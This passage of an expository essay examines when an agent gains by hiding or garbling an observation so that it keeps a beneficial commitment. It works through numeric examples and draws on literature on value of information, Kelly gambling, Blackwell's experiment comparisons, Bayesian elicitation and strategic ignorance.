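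An accurate predictor can make the observation easy to guess. In transparent Newcomb, where she is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent committed to leaving box A behind almost always finds box B full. Suppose the agent also faces $n$ side bets, each paying 100 dollars for correctly naming whether box B is full. A blindfolded agent that takes only box B can say "full" every time and win 99 per cent of these bets, so the blindfold costs it an average of 1 dollar per bet. The total collateral loss is $10 + n$ dollars, including the 10 dollars from the protected decision.

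The agent's policy changes the odds of the observation here, although the additive formula assumes it doesn't. The formula still gives the right total because a side bet is just as easy to guess when the box is 99 per cent likely to be empty as when it is 99 per cent likely to be full. An uncommitted agent that looks earns $11{,}000 + 100n$, while a blindfolded one earns $990{,}000 + 99n$, and the two amounts are equal only at 979,000 side bets. If the predictor never erred, the committed agent would always see a full box, and the blindfold would cost nothing however many bets there were.

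The predictor's accuracy has no such effect in the coin case. The coin lands heads half the time however well she forecasts the agent, and each hidden side bet still costs 50 dollars. A better predictor reduces the loss from blinding only if her forecast helps determine what the agent would have observed.

### When the sum misleads

Adding up separate losses gives the wrong total when the payoffs of different decisions interact. Suppose ten bets on the coin share a single prize of 100 dollars, which the agent wins if at least one of its answers is right. If each bet were the only one, the agent would lose 50 dollars by blinding itself, and ten such losses add up to 500. But a blinded agent can guarantee the prize by answering heads in one bet and tails in another, so it loses nothing.

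Payoffs can also reinforce each other. If ten bets pay 100 dollars each, with a 5,000-dollar bonus for getting all ten right, an informed agent collects 6,000 dollars. A blinded agent does best by giving the same answer every time, which earns 3,000 dollars on average. It therefore loses 3,000 dollars, six times the 500 it would lose without the bonus.

Adding an option to a decision, unlike adding another decision, can reduce the loss from blinding. Suppose one side bet lets the agent take 80 dollars instead of naming the coin. An informed agent still earns 100 dollars, but a blinded one takes the 80, so the loss from blinding on that bet falls from 50 dollars to 20. If every side bet included this option, blinding would be better than looking as long as there were no more than 247 bets.

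*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) studies which new options have this effect. In one example, a doctor treats a hand that may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture. At first she can only apply a cast or do nothing. If surgery becomes available, any information is at least as valuable to her as it was before, whatever her prior beliefs. She chooses surgery only when she is confident that the fracture is displaced, and in those cases she would otherwise have applied a cast.

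A course of exercises, by contrast, does fairly well for both sprains and fractures, so it replaces both of her original options at intermediate probabilities. If she thinks a sprain and a fracture are equally likely, a test that shifts her opinion only slightly is now worthless, because she prescribes the exercises whatever the result. The same test was useful when she had only two options. Whitmeyer proves that information becomes more valuable in every case exactly when the new value function minus the old one is convex. De Lara's converse starts from this condition.

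The loss from hiding an observation also depends on what else the agent knows. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call signals *substitutes* if each is worth less when the agent has the others, and *complements* if each is worth more. They give the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer and a cloudy sky are substitutes because they give her much of the same information. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements because rain is much more likely when the two are close together, and she needs both to know whether they are.

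In the extreme case of substitutes, two signals report the same flip of a fair coin. An agent that hides one report and reads the other loses nothing on its side bets, but it doesn't protect itself either, because it still learns when the coin falls tails and then refuses to sign. Blinding works only if the agent hides every copy of the information, and then it suffers the full collateral loss.

Chen and Waggoner construct the opposite extreme from two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent must predict whether the bits differ. Knowing one bit leaves the odds at one half, but knowing both gives the answer. On a 100-dollar bet, each bit is worth nothing on its own, yet hiding one from an agent that has the other costs it 50 dollars. If the two bits together encoded how the predictor's coin landed, hiding either one would be enough to protect the agent's signature. Hiding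 the other as well would cost the agent nothing more on bets about the coin.

An agent that hides one signal and relies on a substitute for all its harmless decisions has to check that substitute against the decisions it faces. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, use a definition strict enough to cover all of those decisions, under which two signals are substitutes only if each makes the other less valuable in every decision problem. Chen and Waggoner define substitutes and complements for one decision problem at a time and find that, apart from trivial cases, signals are not substitutes for every problem.

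### When outcomes reveal the observation

A blinded agent may learn how the coin fell from the results of its own bets. After naming heads on the first side bet, it knows the coin fell heads if the bet pays and tails if it doesn't. It can then win all the remaining bets. Whether this helps depends on when the form arrives.

Suppose the agent has ten side bets, and it signs the form first and then settles the bets one at a time. It expects 4,950 dollars from the form, 50 from the first bet and 900 from the other nine, or 5,900 in all. The collateral loss is 50 dollars, compared with 500 when all the results come at the end. Hiding the coin only until the agent has signed removes most of the loss from blinding.

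If the first result arrives before the form, however, the agent knows how the coin fell by the time it has to sign, so it earns nothing from the form. It makes 50 dollars from the first bet and 900 from the rest, for a total of 950, which is 50 dollars less than if it had looked at the coin from the start. To stay blind until the protected decision is over, the agent must put off every settlement, bank statement or message that depends on the coin.

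### A channel blinded for many rounds

All the side bets reuse one observation. An agent that blinds a whole channel gives up a new observation every round, and its loss can grow much faster if it would have reinvested its winnings.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before other people know them. The teams are evenly matched, so she can bet at even money. If the wire is perfect, she stakes everything on each game and doubles her money, turning one dollar into 1,024 dollars after ten games. Without the wire, her bets are fair and she can expect to finish with one dollar, so cutting the wire costs her 1,023 dollars in expectation.

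This loss is so large because the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. With a perfect wire he makes ten dollars in ten weeks, and without it he expects to break even. His loss is the sum of ten one-dollar losses, as in the additive formula.

Suppose that a perfect wire also carries the result of the predictor's coin toss, and that the gambler who reinvests can only cut the wire off completely. She starts with one dollar, and the predictor pays only after the last game. Cutting the wire protects the 4,950 dollars from signing but costs her $2^N - 1$ dollars over $N$ rounds. Over twelve rounds she loses 4,095 dollars, so cutting the wire is still worthwhile. Over thirteen she loses 8,191 dollars, so she would do better to keep the wire and lose the predictor's money.

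Kelly measures the value of the wire by its effect on the growth rate of her capital, which he defines as the average number of doublings per round in the long run. The measure rests on *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For an event $X$ with outcomes of probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

so a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The *mutual information* between the event and a signal $Y$ is the average reduction in entropy from seeing the signal:

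$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after the gambler has seen $Y$. Kelly proved that, when rounds are independent, side information raises the gambler's highest possible growth rate by exactly the reduction in uncertainty, $H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$. This holds even if the odds are unfair, as long as the bookmaker keeps no share of the stakes. In a game with two equally likely outcomes, an error-free wire carries one bit per round and so adds one doubling per round.

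A wire that is right 90 per cent of the time carries about 0.53 bits. The gambler's capital grows fastest if she stakes 80 per cent of it on each report, the difference between the wire's chances of being right and wrong. If nine out of ten reports are right, her dollar becomes about 40 dollars. Staking everything each time would raise her expected capital to 357 dollars, but a single wrong report would ruin her, and the chance of at least one in ten rounds is about 65 per cent. How much she loses by cutting the wire therefore depends on whether she cares about expected dollars or growth.

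Kelly chose growth because logarithms of capital add up over repeated bets, so the additive formula returns in another form. If each round's payoff is the logarithm of the factor by which capital grows, the loss from cutting the wire is the sum of the mutual information in all the rounds. If she cuts a perfect wire for ten rounds, she loses ten bits, or ten doublings of her capital.

The loss is much smaller if the rounds share one observation and the gambler sees the results as she goes. Suppose all ten bets are on the same coin toss, still at even money. Without the wire, she can sit out the first round, see the result and double her money in each of the other nine. She ends with 512 dollars, compared with 1,024 with the wire, so she loses one doubling instead of ten.

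Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2008), in *On Directed Information and Gambling*, extend Kelly's result to rounds that depend on one another. Side information then counts only for what it adds to past outcomes. In their example, two horses race repeatedly, and the last winner loses the next race with probability $p$. Before each race the gambler gets a tip that is wrong with probability $q$. In the long run the tips raise her growth rate by

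$$h\big(p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big) - h(q),$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. If $p = 0$, the same horse always wins and the gain is zero, because after one race she needs no tips. If $p = 1/2$, past results are useless and the formula gives Kelly's answer, $1 - h(q)$. Between these extremes, if the last winner wins again 80 per cent of the time and the tips are right 75 per cent of the time, the gain is about 0.12 bits per race, compared with 0.19 for independent races.

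In a general stock market, the same measure is only an upper bound. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) proves that signals can't raise an investor's growth rate by more than the information they add beyond past outcomes. An investor who chooses not to see the signals may therefore lose less than this bound.

### Signals that are better for every decision

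The additive formula requires the agent to know which harmless decisions it will face. An agent that doesn't know can still ask whether one signal is at least as good as another for every harmless decision it might face. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) answers this question for experiments, which are procedures whose results have different probabilities in different states of the world. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, for any set of available actions, a statistician using it can achieve every combination of expected losses across the states that she could achieve with the other.

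Blackwell shows that this is true whenever she can simulate the second experiment from the first by randomizing, without knowing the true state. For example, if a report on a fair coin toss is right 90 per cent of the time and she reverses it at random one time in five, the result is right 74 per cent of the time. She can do anything with the better report that she could do with the poorer one, by first reversing it at random like this. Replacing an observation with a noisier or coarser signal of it is called *garbling*.

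In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse, that a more informative experiment can always simulate a less informative one, but only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction. If one experiment can simulate another, then $n$ independent runs of the first can also simulate $n$ independent runs of the second, so a channel that is better in this sense for one round is better over many independent rounds.

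Many pairs of signals have no ranking, as one of Blackwell's examples shows. In a water-tank version of it, the level is low, middle or high, each with probability one third. A good gauge always reads "low" when the level is low and "high" when it is high, and gives either reading with equal probability when the level is middle. A bad gauge reads "high" 49 per cent of the time at a low level, 50 per cent at a middle level and 52 per cent at a high one. The good gauge carries two thirds of a bit of information about the level, and the bad one less than a thousandth of a bit.

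But the bad gauge is better for one decision. Suppose a ticket costs a third of 100 dollars and pays 100 dollars if the level is in the middle. The probability of a middle level is exactly one third whatever the good gauge reads, so the reading is useless for deciding whether to buy. When the bad gauge reads "low", that probability rises to 33.6 per cent, and buying the ticket has an expected profit of about 22 cents. Mutual information measures a signal's value to Kelly's gambler, but an agent with other decisions can't use it to work out which of two gauges it would lose less by giving up.

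A blank signal ranks below every other signal, including a partly garbled one, because the agent can simulate it by ignoring what it sees. So no harmless decision can lose more when the agent garbles an observation than when it hides the observation completely.

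## How narrower blinding recovers most of the loss

With ten side bets, an agent that hides the coin's result from all its decisions expects 500 dollars less than one that commits to a policy, although it only needed to hide the result from the decision to sign. Often it can hide less. It can hide the result from the signing decision alone and use it for the side bets, wait to look until it has signed, or garble the observation and act on a clue that is usually right.

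| Course | Total with $n$ side bets | With ten side bets |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the coin from every decision | $4{,}950 + 50n$ | 5,450 |
| Hide it from the signing decision only | $4{,}950 + 100n$ | 5,950 |
| Look only after signing, all bets still open | $4{,}950 + 100n$ | 5,950 |
| Act on a clue that is right 98 per cent of the time | $4{,}950 + 98n$ | 5,930 |
| Commit to signing | $4{,}950 + 100n$ | 5,950 |

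These totals come from the same invented side bets. They also assume an evidential agent, because a causal agent may refuse to sign even when it can't see the coin.

### What an observation is worth to one decision

An *influence diagram* is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows that show what depends on what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) traces the diagrams to Howard and Matheson (1984). An arrow into a decision is an *information link*, which means that the agent knows what is at the other end when it makes that decision. In the coin case, an agent that sees the coin has one link from the toss to the signature and one to each of the $n$ side bets. Hiding the coin from the whole agent removes all $n+1$ links, while hiding it from the signing decision removes only the link to the signature.

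Some work on these diagrams assumes "no forgetting", which means that each decision may depend on everything the agent saw or did earlier. Under that assumption, an agent can't look at the coin for a side bet and then sign without knowing how it landed. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) drops the assumption and uses limited-memory diagrams, in which a decision may depend only on what its own links supply. Limited-memory diagrams can represent an agent that knows something when making one decision but not when making another.

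The value of an observation $X$ for a decision $D$ is the best expected utility the agent can reach with the link from $X$ to $D$, minus the best it can reach without that link:

$$\text{VoI}(X,D) = V^*_{X\to D} - V^*_{X\not\to D}.$$

The difference equals the collateral loss from hiding $X$ from $D$ alone, so it is never negative. Seeing the coin adds 50 dollars to the value of each side bet and nothing to the value of the signature. The link from the coin to the signature is the one that tempts an uncommitted agent to refuse, so the agent can remove that link without losing any money.

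An agent can sometimes identify worthless links without knowing any probabilities or payoffs. The link from an observation to a decision is worthless if, given the agent's act and everything else it observes, the observation carries no further information about the payoffs that the act can affect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply this test to a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, the school an applicant attended affects the grade but gender doesn't, so the university loses no accuracy by hiding gender from the model. They prove that, for a single decision, any link the test doesn't show to be worthless is valuable under some probabilities and payoffs.

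When an agent makes several decisions, deleting one worthless link can make another worthless, so the test has to be repeated until no links fail it. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that this procedure is complete for observations of chance events in *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules its earlier decisions followed. The test shows only that a surviving link could have value, so the link may still be worth very little in a particular case.

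These tests are harder to apply when there is a predictor. In the framework of Everitt and colleagues, only a decision's effects can depend on the policy the agent chooses. A forecast made before the agent signs isn't an effect of signing, yet it does depend on the agent's policy. So the tests seem to apply to the harmless decisions, but not to the signature without some repair. One repair would be to add a node for the agent's policy, with arrows to both the signature and the forecast.

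### Keeping the signer uninformed

Suppose a firm has one office that places the side bets and another that signs forms. The betting office sees the coin and wins every bet. The signing office doesn't see it, so it signs, and the firm earns $4{,}950 + 100n$ dollars, as much as if it had committed. This works only if the betting office reveals nothing about the coin to the signing office before the form is signed.

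Removing the direct link from the coin isn't enough, because a decision made after seeing the coin can reveal how it landed. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a case in which an agent sees a random bit before its first decision, and sees only that first decision before its second. The agent earns 1 if its second decision matches the bit. It can succeed every time by copying the bit in its first decision and repeating that choice in its second. Without a link between the two decisions, it can't average more than 0.5.

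Copying helps the agent in their example but would harm the firm. If the betting office files its slips where the signing office can read them, the signing office can learn from a slip naming tails that the coin fell tails. The signing office then refuses, the predictor foresees this, and the firm's total falls to $100n$ dollars. The firm can safely share its bank balance. An informed betting office wins all its bets, so the balance rises by $100n$ dollars whichever way the coin fell. If the betting office were guessing, its results would reveal the coin, as in the earlier example of bets settled one at a time.

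Limiting how much one decision can transmit to another doesn't help much with a coin, because the result of a toss is only one bit and any yes-or-no choice that the signing office can see can reveal it. In a more complicated example, Carey and colleagues find that a direct observation becomes worthless because an intermediate decision can work out the answer and pass it on in a single bit. They restore its value by making the hidden quantity two bits long while the intermediate decision can still transmit only one.

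Diagrams for divided agents can also fall outside the proven criterion. The example with the copied bit isn't soluble, because the earlier decision has information that the later one needs but lacks. Carey and colleagues prove that observations can have value in a wide class of such diagrams, but it is still unknown whether the most general known test is complete.

An agent loses nothing by hiding an observation from a decision that would otherwise need it if a later, informed decision controls the same payoff. Suppose a clerk fills in each betting slip, and a manager who has seen the coin can correct the slip before it is submitted. Showing the clerk the coin then wins no extra bets. If the clerk also signs the forms, the firm can hide the coin from the clerk altogether and still win every bet.

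Separating decisions can't recover a loss within the signing decision. In the impostor case, one message reveals both how the coin fell and whether the form is genuine. If the firm uses this message for the side bets but never shows it to the signing office, it earns $2{,}960 + 100n$, 1,000 dollars less than with commitment. A mail clerk could recover that money by opening the message and telling the signing office only who sent the form. The signing office would then sign genuine forms and refuse false ones without knowing how the coin fell, and the total would rise to $3{,}960 + 100n$.

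### Looking after signing

An agent that remembers everything and can't divide itself may still be able to sign before looking. If every side bet is still open when it has signed, it earns $4{,}950 + 100n$, the same as with commitment. If $k$ bets close before the form arrives, it has to guess those and loses 50 dollars on each. With ten bets, four of which close early, it expects 5,750 dollars, provided it doesn't learn the results of those four until it has signed.

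Waiting may also reduce what a bet pays. If a late bet pays 80 dollars instead of 100, the agent should still wait, because guessing early earns only 50 on average. If a late bet pays less than 50, the agent should guess early.

Delay works badly if the agent doesn't know when the form will come. If the predictor may send it on any day of the year and the side bets close on the first evening, the agent has to guess on every side bet, as it would if it were completely blind.

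### A clue that is usually right

Sometimes the agent can't separate its decisions or choose their order, and has to use whatever it knows in every decision. It can still have a machine read the coin and give it a single clue, "heads" or "tails", that is right with probability $q \ge 1/2$.

When the coin falls tails, the agent may now get either clue, so whether it would sign may depend on which one it gets. Suppose that on heads the predictor pays $10,000 times the chance that the agent would have signed on tails. Suppose also that an evidential agent treats signing after getting one clue as settling what it does whenever it gets that clue, but not what it does when it gets the other. The threshold that follows is calculated from these assumptions and is not a published result.

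After a "tails" clue, the agent believes with probability $1-q$ that the coin really fell heads. In that case the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would have done on tails, when it would have received a "tails" clue with probability $q$. Signing on this clue therefore increases the payment by $10{,}000q$ dollars, and the expected gain is $q(1-q)\times 10{,}000$. If the clue is right, which has probability $q$, signing costs 100 dollars. The agent signs if

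$$10{,}000\,q(1-q) > 100\,q, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q < 0.99.$$

After a "heads" clue, the expected gain from signing is the same, but the expected cost is only $100(1-q)$. The agent therefore signs after this clue at any accuracy of at least one half. As long as $q$ is below 0.99, it signs whatever the clue, earns 4,950 dollars from the predictor and wins each side bet with probability $q$. At $q = 0.98$, its total is $4{,}950 + 98n$.

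With the clue, the agent loses only 2 dollars per bet compared with commitment, so using the clue is better than looking until there are 2,475 side bets, rather than 99 with complete blindness.

The protection fails abruptly once $q$ exceeds 0.99, because the agent then signs only on a "heads" clue and the form is worth $4{,}950(1-q)$ dollars. Raising the accuracy from just below 0.99 to just above it reduces the value from 4,950 dollars to less than 50. In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of signing on tails to the predictor's payment on heads. If the predictor paid only 1,000 dollars, the threshold would be 0.90. An agent unsure of the stakes should therefore choose a clue with accuracy well below the threshold.

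The agent does better when the machine misreports only one side of the coin than when it misreports both. Suppose the machine always reports tails correctly but reports heads as "tails" 2 per cent of the time. When the clue is "tails", there is about a 2 per cent chance that the coin fell heads. Signing then has an expected gain of about 196 dollars and an expected cost of about 98, so the agent signs. The clue is right 99 per cent of the time overall, and the total is $4{,}950 + 99n$.

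The agent must not collect separate clues for separate bets. If two independent clues, each 98 per cent accurate, both read "tails", the coin almost certainly fell tails, and the agent refuses to sign. It signs if at least one clue reads "heads", but this is rare when the coin falls tails, so the form is worth only about 196 dollars. The second clue doesn't help with the bets either, because the agent has to guess when the clues disagree, so its overall win rate is still 98 per cent.

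The assumption about what signing shows matters most when there are many possible clues. Suppose an otherwise blind agent receives forms with serial numbers from 1 to 200, printed at random. If it assumes that signing form 17 shows only what it does with form 17, signing has an expected gain of 25 dollars and an expected cost of 50, so it refuses every form, even though the numbers are unrelated to the coin. A more plausible agent would take signing one number as evidence that it would sign the others too. With only two clues, the choice of assumption makes little difference. If the agent takes signing on "tails" to show that it would sign on either clue, and refusing to show that it would refuse on either, the threshold becomes 100/101, or about 0.9901.

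### Garbling in place of commitment

Economists have studied garbling in games where one person sends a message and another acts on it. Like a predictor, the sender anticipates how the receiver will respond and chooses the message accordingly. The receiver may get a more informative message if she arranges to see it less clearly.

In the 2020 version of *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer gives the example of a chief operations officer deciding whether to close a local branch. The branch is viable with probability 2/3, and the officer gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and decides whether to invest in new equipment. He gets 2 if the branch stays open, and a further 1 if he invests in a viable branch or doesn't invest in a failing one.

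If the officer sees the investment decision, she learns nothing from it. She would close a branch whose manager's choice showed that it was failing, so the manager of a failing branch would make whichever choice kept it open. She keeps the branch open and is right two thirds of the time, which gives her a payoff of 2/3. If she sees nothing, the manager of a failing branch has no reason to pretend and doesn't invest. But she can't use his choice, so her payoff is still 2/3.

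The officer does better if a middle manager sees the investment decision and reports on it imperfectly. If the branch manager invests, the report is always "fine". If he doesn't, it is "bad" half the time and "fine" the other half. The branch manager of a failing branch now gets 2 whether he invests or not, and in the equilibrium that is best for the officer, he doesn't invest. The officer closes the branch after a "bad" report, because she then knows it is failing, and keeps it open after a "fine" one, because it is then viable with probability 4/5. She is right about every viable branch and half the failing ones, so her payoff is 5/6.

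The middle manager can't report bad news any more often. If he reported it 60 per cent of the time, the manager of a failing branch would get only 1.8 from not investing, so that manager would invest, and the reports would become useless. As with the clue about the coin, the receiver benefits most from the most accurate signal that doesn't change the other party's behaviour.

An officer who could see whether the manager invested and commit to a response would also get 5/6. She would promise that if he didn't invest, she would close the branch only half the time. If the promise weren't binding, she would break it, because on seeing that he hadn't invested, she would know the branch was failing and always close it. The middle manager's reports remove the opportunity to break the promise.

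Whitmeyer proves that the best garbling is as good as commitment whenever the receiver has two actions and cares about the message only for what it reveals. This holds for any number of states and messages. The proof treats the garbled signal as a recommendation to take one action or the other, issued with the same probabilities that a committed receiver would use. It then shows that the receiver will follow the recommendation.

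As *Bayesian Elicitation* explains in its 2024 revision, a receiver with two actions has only one way to disobey a recommendation. If the officer disobeys "close" and obeys "keep open", she always keeps the branch open. She could have done that without any information, so it can't be worth more to her than the best commitment. In symbols, let $\mu_\theta$ be the probability of state $\theta$, let $v_\theta$ and $w_\theta$ be the receiver's payoffs there from the first and second action, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the chance that the signal recommends the first. The best commitment is worth at least as much as always taking the first action:

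$$\sum_\theta \mu_\theta\big[\pi_\theta v_\theta + (1-\pi_\theta)w_\theta\big] \ge \sum_\theta \mu_\theta v_\theta.$$

Subtracting $\sum_\theta \mu_\theta\pi_\theta v_\theta$ from both sides gives

$$\sum_\theta \mu_\theta(1-\pi_\theta)w_\theta \ge \sum_\theta \mu_\theta(1-\pi_\theta)v_\theta.$$

The second inequality shows that when the signal recommends the second action, the receiver does at least as well by obeying as by taking the first. The same argument works when the signal recommends the first action.

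Garbling still requires a weaker kind of commitment. The receiver must bind herself to the signal before the sender chooses his message, and he must know that she has. If the officer could phone the branch after a "fine" report and ask whether the manager had invested, the manager would expect her to call, and she would be back to 2/3.

The 2020 version also gives an example with an email filter. A job candidate can tell a school that he is interested, which lowers his payoff by 1/3. His quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An interview gives both him and the school a payoff equal to his quality, and the school gets 2/3 if it doesn't interview him. If the school reads every message and interviews everyone who sends one, candidates with quality above 1/3 will write. Their average quality is 2/3, so the school gains nothing by interviewing them. If a filter deletes about 42 per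 cent of the messages at random, only candidates with quality above about 0.58 will write, and the school's payoff rises from 0.667 to about 0.696.

Blinding can do worse than commitment even with two actions if the receiver cares about the message itself. Whitmeyer describes a firm that would hire any applicant but finds educated workers more productive. It would like to commit to hiring only educated applicants, so that applicants study. No garbling can make it reject uneducated applicants, because it prefers to hire no matter what it learns.

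### Beyond two actions

With three actions, the receiver can disobey a recommendation without ignoring the signal entirely, and commitment can be strictly better. One counterexample in *Bayesian Elicitation* can be told as a bank choosing between a large loan, a small loan and no loan. The applicant knows his type and wants a loan of either size.

| Applicant | Probability | Bank's payoff: large loan | Small loan | No loan |
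|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/4 | 0 | 13/24 | 1 |
| Middling | 1/4 | 1 | 13/24 | 0 |
| Strong | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A committed bank gives weak applicants a small loan and everyone else a large one. The applicants have no reason to lie, since they like both loans equally, and the bank's average payoff is 133/96, or about 1.39. A bank that only garbles the applications can't copy this policy, because it would learn from a recommendation to make a small loan that the applicant is weak, and would then prefer to lend nothing. The best garbling yields 67/52, or about 1.29, which the bank can also get by reading the applications directly. Giving everyone a large loan yields 1.25.

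With two actions, a receiver who uses the best garbling also never loses by learning something publicly before the game. This fails in the loan example too, where a free public test of the applicant lowers the bank's average payoff under the best garbling from about 1.288 to 1.279. A committed bank gets 133/96 (about 1.385) on average with or without the test.

A third action gives commitment an advantage only in some cases. In an example from the 2024 revision, the receiver wants her action to match a state that is either 0 or 1, and can also choose a value in between. The sender prefers higher actions and is slightly averse to lying. If state 1 is likely enough, a committed receiver sometimes takes the intermediate action when the sender admits that the state is 0, to reward his honesty. Without commitment, a recommendation to take that action would reveal that the state is 0, so she would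 choose 0 instead. If state 1 is less likely, a committed receiver uses only the two extreme actions, and garbling does as well as commitment.

An agent that uses one shared clue for $n$ yes-or-no decisions has $2^n$ joint actions rather than two, so a signature and ten side bets give it 2,048. Whitmeyer's theorem therefore doesn't by itself extend to many decisions that share a clue. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions, and the paper doesn't discuss the case. In the coin case, the 98 per cent clue falls $2n$ dollars short of commitment, and even one-sided noise of 2 per cent leaves a gap of $n$ dollars. An agent with a separate signal for each decision can close that gap by sending the true result to every side bet and a blank to the signature, as the firm with two offices does.

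## Economic models of agents that cannot commit

In Whitmeyer's example of the local branch, the chief operations officer needed an imperfect report because she would have broken any promise about how to use a perfect one. Since the 1990s economists have modelled several other people in her position, including a smoker, an employer and a journal editor. Each can do better by knowing less, but only for some stakes and probabilities. The smoker, employer and editor examples below use made-up figures and are much simpler than the published models.

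### A smoker who stops learning

*Present bias* is the tendency to give extra weight to the present. In the usual model, a person counts today's pleasures and pains in full and multiplies all later ones by the same factor, which is less than one. Suppose the factor is one half, and a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 40 at once but does her some harm the next day. When she thinks about tomorrow's party, she halves both the pleasure and the harm, so she wants to smoke there only if the harm is below 40. At the party itself, she counts the pleasure in full but still halves the harm, so she smokes if the harm is below 80. If the harm is 60, she will smoke at the party, even though today she wants not to smoke there.

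She doesn't know how harmful the cigarette is. The harm is 20 with probability 0.2, 60 with probability 0.5 and 160 with probability 0.3. She could find out which by taking a free test today.

| Course | Harm 20 (0.2) | Harm 60 (0.5) | Harm 160 (0.3) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the test, decide at the party | 20 | −20 | 0 | −6 |
| Decline the test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the test, committed to smoking only if the harm is 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

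The entries are pleasure minus harm. She halves all of them from today's standpoint, which doesn't change the ranking. If she declines the test, the average harm is 82, just enough to stop her from smoking at the party. A person who could commit would take the test, smoke if the news was good, and abstain if it was middling. The collateral loss from declining is 4.

Not knowing the harm keeps her from smoking only because the worst case is likely enough. If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.55 and 0.25, the average harm would be 77. Without the test, she would then smoke and lose 37 on average, so she would do better to take it.

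*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies a person who can sample free information about a harmful good but can't commit to what she will later consume or learn. It treats her as a series of selves, each choosing at one date, and looks for equilibria in which each self's choice depends only on her beliefs at the time. In some of these equilibria, she stops learning before she knows the full harm. The paper proves that she is strictly better off in every such equilibrium than in the one where she learns everything.

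She may do best to learn something and then stop. Suppose the test has two steps, and the first reveals only whether the harm is 20. If it is, she smokes and gains 20. If it isn't, the average harm rises to 97.5 and she abstains. The first step alone is therefore worth 4, as much as commitment. The second step would distinguish a harm of 60 from one of 160. If she took it after learning that the harm isn't 20, she would lose 12.5 on average, because she would smoke whenever the harm was 60.

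At the party, however, she may be tempted to take the second step. A cigarette with a harm of 60 then seems worth 10 to her (40 minus half of 60). She has a reason to resist if there will be more parties, because she can't forget what she learns. Suppose each party has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, so she can expect nine more. From tonight's standpoint, each later cigarette counts as a loss of 10. If she learned that the harm is 60, she would therefore gain 10 tonight and lose 90 later.

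This restraint depends on what she expects herself to do at later parties. If she thinks she will take the test at the next party, she may as well take it now, so learning everything is an equilibrium too. If she knew which party would be the last, she would take the test there. Knowing this, she would have no reason to refuse it at the party before, or at any earlier one.

People can also avoid information in ways other than declining a test. In a review of work on such preferences, Brocas and Carrillo (2000) explain that a person may make an irreversible investment that she expects to lose money, only because waiting would bring information she doesn't want her later self to have. She may also give up an activity altogether, even though moderate consumption would be better if she could keep to it.

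### An employer who learns why a worker failed

Information can also weaken a threat against somebody else. In *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), Crémer shows that a principal may lose when finding out about an agent's performance becomes cheaper. She then finds it harder to commit to threats, so the agent has less reason to perform.

Suppose an employer hires a worker who has a 50 per cent chance of being able, and neither of them knows whether he is. He decides whether to make an effort, which costs him 20 and which she can't see. An able worker who makes an effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and anyone else fails. A success earns the employer 100. After the first year, she either keeps the worker for a second year or replaces him. In the second year, an able worker is worth 60 to her, an unable one nothing and a replacement 30 on average. Keeping the job is worth 100 to the worker.

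If the employer sees only the result, she dismisses a worker who fails. When she expects him to have tried, a failure leaves only a one-in-six chance that he is able, so he is worth 10 to her and a replacement is worth 30. Trying raises his chance of keeping the job from zero to 40 per cent. That increase is worth 40 to him, so he tries.

If she can also learn whether he is able, she keeps every able worker, including those who fail. His effort no longer affects whether he keeps the job, so he makes none, and every project fails.

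| Course | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn his ability, then decide | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| See only the result | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| Learn his ability, committed to a dismissal rule | 40 | 43.5 | 83.5 |

If she could commit, she would dismiss half of the able workers who fail, just enough to make effort worthwhile. Without commitment, she wouldn't carry out the threat, because each of these dismissals loses her 30. The collateral loss from not knowing his ability is only 1.5, because she can infer most of what she needs to know from the result.

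The example also shows how cheaper information can hurt the employer. When a worker has tried and failed, learning his ability is worth 5 to her, because it gives her a one-in-six chance of saving 30. If an enquiry costs 6, she doesn't enquire when she expects the worker to have tried, and her total is 82. If it costs 4, she enquires after every failure, so the worker stops trying. Every project then fails, she pays for an enquiry each time, and her total falls by half, to 41.

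### An editor who chooses whether to see names

Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, study an evaluator who can't commit to a standard but can choose in advance what she will know. The agent works on a project, and the evaluator forms a subjective impression of its quality. She also sees the agent's ability under informed review but not under blind review. Their applications include academic refereeing and whether a criminal court should hear evidence about a defendant's character.

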